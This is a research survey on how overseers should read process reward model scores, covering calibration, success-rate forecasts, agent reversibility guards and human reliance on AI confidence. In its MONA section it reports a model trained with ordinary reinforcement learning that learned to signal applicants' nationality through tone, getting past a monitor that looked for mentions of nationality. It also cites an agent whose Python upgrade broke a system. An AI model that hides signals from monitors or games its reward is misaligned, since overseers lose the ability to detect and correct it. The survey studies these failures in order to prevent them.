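*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to predict both the immediate effect of an action and its later consequences, including any obstacle the agent can't reverse. In one case, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to make a project run. The upgrade breaks other software and may require reinstalling the system. SafePred kept agents safe in more than 97.6% of cases on two benchmarks. In the DreamGuard experiments, however, it flagged only 37.0% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and 14.7% on ASSE-Security, so its success may not carry over to other kinds of task.

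*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an action is. An action that another tool can exactly undo scores w, a weight between 0 and 1. An action that a tool can only compensate for scores w × (1 − the share lost). With w = 1, a booking that the agent can cancel for a 20% fee would score 0.8. An action that uses something up irreversibly, or has effects outside the system, scores 0. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), POLAR rejects actions that score below a threshold. The score measures whether the agent could repair a mistake, but not how likely the mistake is, so a strict threshold would block a correct payment along with a mistaken one.

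A guard can make such errors less serious by letting the agent try something else. *OSGuard* (2026) labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state.

A system that can restore an earlier state can also correct mistakes after they happen. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined estimates of reversibility with a rollback operation and reduced catastrophic failures by more than 99% in two simple test environments. Rollback was the critical part, but an agent can't roll back an email that someone has already read. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner can't make such actions easier to undo. Developers have to change the tools or the workflow instead, for example by postponing the irreversible step until the rest of the work is finished.

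## What a step score tells an overseer

Before an agent takes an irreversible step, a person or an automatic rule must allow or block it. The right choice depends on what the PRM learned to predict, even when the score is as high as 0.9.

### Three meanings of 0.9

The score may mean that the step is probably correct, that the task will probably succeed, or that success is still reachable. The table shows what a score of 0.9 implies about a single continuation by the completer, assuming the PRM predicts its labels perfectly and each label comes from eight rollouts.

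| What the PRM predicts | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Mistake an overseer could make |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the step is correct | Unknown | Expecting the task to succeed because the step has no error |
| Average label | 0.90 | Assuming that the step has no error |
| Best-case label | 0.25 | Leaving the system alone, although three in four continuations fail |
| Worst-case label | 0.99 | Stopping work that almost always succeeds |

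In the coat example, an overseer who audited the reasoning with a success score would pass the false line D and question the correct line C.

Real solutions show the same gap between correctness and success. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used an evaluator built by their company, FuturixAI, to find the first faulty step in 800 failed solutions to hard mathematics problems. The small model that wrote the solutions then tried again, four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. Around a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the evaluator was finding real errors. But if the text before a flagged step is sound, it should get a correctness score near 1, even though the model fails from there 87% of the time. The success rates are low partly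 because the experiment includes only problems the model had already failed.

### Comparing scores with success rates

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether PRM scores work as success probabilities. Six language models wrote solutions to mathematics problems and continued each prefix eight times. The researchers compared the observed success rate, the share of continuations that were correct, with the PRM's score for the same prefix. They mainly studied the Qwen team's released 7B PRM, on MATH500 and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

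Their main measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts prefixes into bins by score. It then averages the gap between each bin's mean score and mean success rate, weighting each bin by its number of prefixes. Suppose one bin holds 60 prefixes with a mean score of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.35, and another holds 40 with a mean score of 0.50 and a success rate of 0.40. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40.

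| Model that continues | MATH500, raw | MATH500, corrected | AIME, raw | AIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the squared error came from scores that were too high, but ECE does not show the direction of errors. Scores that were too high accounted for at least 96% of the squared error for every model on AIME, and for 71% to 92% on MATH500.

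Park and colleagues conclude that the scores are most inflated for weak models and hard problems. The pattern for hard problems is clear, since five of the six models had a larger error on AIME than on MATH500. The pattern for weak models holds only on MATH500. On AIME, R1-Qwen-7B had the largest error although it solved the most problems, and Llama-3.2-1B had the smallest although it solved almost none. Perhaps the PRM detects the small model's mistakes, while the stronger model's failed solutions look sound for longer.

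A low corrected ECE can also be misleading when a model rarely succeeds. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so a predictor that always output zero would have an ECE of about 0.004 too. R1-Qwen-7B solves 14%, so the same predictor would have an ECE of about 0.14, and the corrected 0.07 is a real improvement.

### A cautious estimate from quantile regression

The simplest corrections convert each raw score into a new one by a fixed rule, such as replacing it with the success rate of its bin. Park and colleagues tried three such methods. These helped when a model's scores were all too high but typically failed on AIME, because two prefixes with the same raw score always get the same corrected score. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the PRM for each model, so that the correction could depend on the kind of question and the position of the step.

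They also replaced the single score with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. If s is the observed success rate and q the prediction for quantile level β, the loss is

β × max(0, s − q) + (1 − β) × max(0, q − s).

At β = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size. If F(q) is the share of success rates at or below the prediction q, the expected loss has slope F(q) − β, so it is lowest where that share equals β.

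Suppose the PRM gives the same score to a group of prefixes because it cannot tell them apart, and 20% of them have a success probability of 0.1, 60% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.9. The mean and the median are both 0.5, but the 10% quantile is 0.1. An overseer who plans for 0.5 will badly overestimate one prefix in five, even though 0.5 is a calibrated score for the group. Using the low quantile guards against this error. The quantile reflects the spread of success probabilities among prefixes that look alike to the PRM, whereas tail-risk measures for a single prefix reflect the spread of its possible outcomes.

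With only eight rollouts per prefix, sampling noise makes the low quantile too conservative. If every prefix in a group had a success probability of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of the observed rates would still be 0.25.

### What a misread score costs

A system that can recognise a right answer may need several tries to find one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the number of tries needed to succeed at least once with probability C is

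N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If each try from a prefix has a 0.1 chance of success, it takes 44 tries to have a 99% chance of at least one success. A PRM trained perfectly on best-case labels from eight rollouts would score this prefix 0.57, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. Someone who reads 0.57 as the chance of success per try will calculate that six tries are enough for the 99% target, but six tries have only a 47% chance of producing at least one success.

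The same error occurs at every value of p. A best-case score r from K rollouts satisfies 1 − r = (1 − p)^K, so ln(1 − r) is K times ln(1 − p), and the calculated budget is K times too small before rounding. With eight rollouts, a budget meant to give a 99% chance of success gives about 44%.

Park and colleagues used the formula to set a separate budget for each question, with a target of 99% and at most 64 tries. The PRM scored the question before the model wrote anything, and later chose among the finished solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500.

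| Model | One try | 64 tries | Budget from raw score | Budget from corrected 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 (1 try) | 46.2 (41 tries) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 (1 try) | 62.2 (23 tries) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 (1 try) | 83.7 (15 tries) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 (1 try) | 85.7 (20 tries) |

The raw scores cut the average budget to 1.04 tries, which erased the gain from sampling. The corrected scores kept most of the gain and saved between a third and three quarters of the tries. They saved little on AIME, where every model still averaged at least 58 tries. The AIME accuracies are too noisy to compare. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 18.9% with an average of 58 tries and 11.7% with 64.

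A budget of one try implies that the PRM gave nearly every question a score of at least 0.99 before any solution steps were written. That score is far too high as a forecast of Llama-3.2-1B's success, but it is reasonable as a judgement of correctness, because a solution with no steps contains no errors. The raw budget was also the same for all six models, because the PRM's input does not identify the model that will answer.

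Other PRMs did less damage. Raw scores from Math-Shepherd's PRM led to an average of 5.5 tries on MATH500, which kept about 60% to 95% of the gain from 64 tries.

### Predicting the whole range of success rates

Quantile regression learns each quantile separately, so it can predict a lower value for the 60% quantile than for the 50% quantile, which is impossible for real quantiles. It also predicts only the quantiles its developers chose before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with *optimal transport*, the mathematical theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For numbers on a line, this means matching the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. The method learns such a matching from PRM scores to observed success rates, conditioned on the PRM's internal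 representation of the prefix. A higher quantile therefore never gets a lower value, and a user can ask for any quantile without retraining.

A system that has the whole range of success probabilities can choose the smallest budget N for which the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over that range reaches the target. For the group with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a 99% target needs 29 tries. Planning with the mean gives 7 tries, which succeed 90% of the time on average, and planning with the 10% quantile gives 44.

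For the Qwen PRM, the method lowered the average ECE by 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. The MATH500 figure is inflated because some of the test problems were also used to train the method. On AIME, the error for R1-Qwen-7B fell only from 0.77 to 0.42. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, the method worsened average calibration on AIME, and the error for R1-Qwen-7B rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald acknowledge that their method can't recover useful estimates from a PRM that ranks prefixes badly, and that it is sensitive to changes in the type of problem.

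Their results do not show that optimal transport is better than the original quantile regression. They compared it with their own simpler version of quantile regression, which had an error of 0.43 on AIME for R1-Qwen-7B, whereas Park and colleagues reported 0.07. The two papers also report different uncorrected errors for this pair of models (0.77 and 0.51), so their figures are not comparable.

### Why the scores are too high

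Best-case labels could in principle explain the Qwen PRM's optimism, since a perfect predictor of best-case labels from eight rollouts can exceed p by as much as 0.65. But the Qwen team also filtered those labels for correctness, the AIME problems were harder than the calibration problems, and the PRM had no information about which model would continue. The calibration studies tested finished PRMs, so they can't separate these causes.

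Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on average labels, so the definition of the label could not inflate its scores. On familiar problems, its errors centred on zero when the completer used for the training labels also supplied the test rollouts. The overestimates described earlier came from tests in which a weaker model completed the solutions. A change of completer can therefore cause overestimation even without best-case labels.

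A change in the type of problem can also make scores inaccurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a solver with scores for finished answers, which leave nothing for a completer to add. They had calibrated the scores on other models' answers to problems of mixed difficulty. The average score was slightly too low for the solver's answers to ordinary training problems, but too high for its answers to problems it usually failed. On those problems, the average score was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were right.

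Best-case labels alone don't explain why the Qwen PRM does worse than Math-Shepherd's. Math-Shepherd's PRM was trained on unfiltered best-case labels, yet Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald measured a lower raw ECE for it with all six models on both benchmarks. However, Math-Shepherd used a much weaker completer, which may have lowered its PRM's scores, so this comparison is also confounded.

Much of the Qwen PRM's error may arise because a step's correctness differs from its chance of leading to success. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the same PRM's scores with human labels of step correctness on ProcessBench. After they adjusted the scores using 100 labelled solutions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.012. Low error was easier to reach because the adjustment and the test used the same kinds of problem. Still, the PRM's scores can be accurate about whether steps are correct but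 far too high as forecasts of success.

To test this directly, researchers could train two PRMs from the same base model and the same rollouts, one on best-case labels and one on average labels, then test both on familiar and unfamiliar problems, with the original completer and with a different one. If the label is the main cause, the two PRMs should already differ on familiar problems with the original completer. The PRM trained on average labels should give scores close to p, and the one trained on best-case labels should give scores close to 1 − (1 − p)^K.

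A general correction for overconfidence can miss the cause if we don't know what it is. Qiao and colleagues give their PRM several output heads, weight each by how well it predicts held-out rollouts, and then shift weight towards the lower predictions. Two equally weighted heads that predict 0.9 and 0.6 might give 0.68 instead of 0.75. The method lowered the average ECE on four benchmarks from 0.26 to 0.19. But if all the heads have learned that a strong completer succeeds 90% of the time, the score remains 0.9 when a weak model takes over. BetaPRM has the same limitation. In its error-detection tests, Li and colleagues subtract half of the predicted standard deviation from the score, which accounts only for uncertainty that the PRM has learned to represent.

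A developer can use records of finished tasks to turn a judgement of a step into a forecast of whether the task will succeed. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a language model grades each part of a tool-using task from 0 to 3. For each type of subgoal, a table then adjusts the grade according to how often tasks with that grade succeeded. If grades of 2 and 3 lead to success equally often, the table raises the 2. Such a table is valid only for the agent whose tasks supplied the success rates.

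### How people use confidence scores

Even a small overstatement can change what people do. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each participant chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

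The rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The overconfident AI raised participants' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated one. Only 26% of the people using it noticed the overconfidence. Understating confidence did similar harm, because people rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

In a second experiment, another 126 participants learned whether the AI was overconfident and saw feedback on each practice answer. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence, and misuse fell. But they also trusted its correct answers less, and the overall result did not improve. Correcting a score before anyone sees it is therefore better than adding a warning.

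Good calibration may not be enough either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers, a task fairly close to checking steps. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times and reported its confidence as the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. This confidence was fairly well calibrated. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which it was at most 62%.

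People who saw the AI's verdict together with its confidence did worse than unaided people on sentences where the AI was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). After the participants had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy.

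The confidence score was more useful for deciding which sentences people should check. Accepting the AI's verdict above 62% confidence and using the majority vote of human checkers below it gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the checkers also saw evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%. An overseer could likewise use step scores to choose which steps to review, without showing the scores to the reviewers. The effect of a cut-off would depend on what the score measures. With best-case scores from eight rollouts, a cut-off of 0.62 would send a step for review only if its success probability was below about 0.11.

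Other studies found mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 items where an AI had low confidence, showing people the AI's answers helped them when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. Giving them separate subtasks, without the AI's answers, did not produce this imbalance.

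These experiments vary how confident an AI appears or what people see, but not the kind of label behind the score. So they don't show whether a reviewer would treat "success is still reachable" differently from "success is likely" if both appeared as 0.9.

### Approval as a forecast

An overseer can also score a step without rollouts, by judging whether it seems a good idea. This approval is a forecast of the step's consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", builds a training method on such forecasts. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result plus the overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

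MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more warmly or more coldly depending on nationality, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to signal nationality through tone.

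Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the approval with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The result became the reward for the rewriting step. The hidden signals came back because the frozen model also responded to tone.

That reward was an average label from a single rollout, with a named completer and no optimism bias. It correctly recorded that biased wording led to more rewarded decisions. Better calibration would not have helped, because the reward did not measure what the overseer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require approval not to depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action, which rules out labels like Math-Shepherd's.

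This protection also blocks brilliant steps that look like mistakes, such as the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, because an overseer will not approve them. The agent still has an incentive to make bad steps look good. However, the forecasts need not be very accurate. In a simple grid world, agents could still learn the intended behaviour from noisy approvals, although with more noise they had to plan further ahead, which weakens the protection.

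An approval is a forecast, so it depends on who continues the work. A research plan may be promising for an experienced team but hopeless for the agent that proposed it. An organisation can compare past approvals with what happened later to see how reliable its overseers are. But if it rewards the agent according to those outcomes, it brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

### What a score should disclose

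A number between 0 and 1 is not enough for an overseer to act on. The developer should state four things with it:

| Item | Example of a useful statement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "The final answer matches the reference answer" | A reader takes likely success for correct reasoning |
| Completer | "Model M, version 2, with a limit of 4,000 tokens" | The score stays the same when a weaker model takes over |
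| Number of tries | "One continuation from this step" | A reader takes reachable success for likely success |
| Error on fresh cases | "Of 400 new steps scored between 0.85 and 0.95, 71% led to success" | Nobody notices that the scores are too high |

If a score measures step correctness, the completer and the number of tries do not apply, and the developer should say so. The developer should then measure the score's error by comparing it with human or formal checks of the steps.

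If 90 of 100 new steps in a score range lead to success, the estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. The margin is wider if many of the steps come from the same few problems, because their results are not independent.

One overall error figure can also hide large differences between subjects. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's evaluator gave an answer a raw score above 0.9, the answer was right 94% of the time on a broad knowledge test, 87% on mathematics problems and 74% on programming tasks. Recalibrating with 100 labelled programming examples lowered the ECE for programming from 0.14 to 0.09.

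The fresh cases should also match how the system uses the scores. If a search keeps the highest-scoring of 64 steps, the developer should measure the error on the steps the search keeps, because a step is more likely to be kept if its score is too high.
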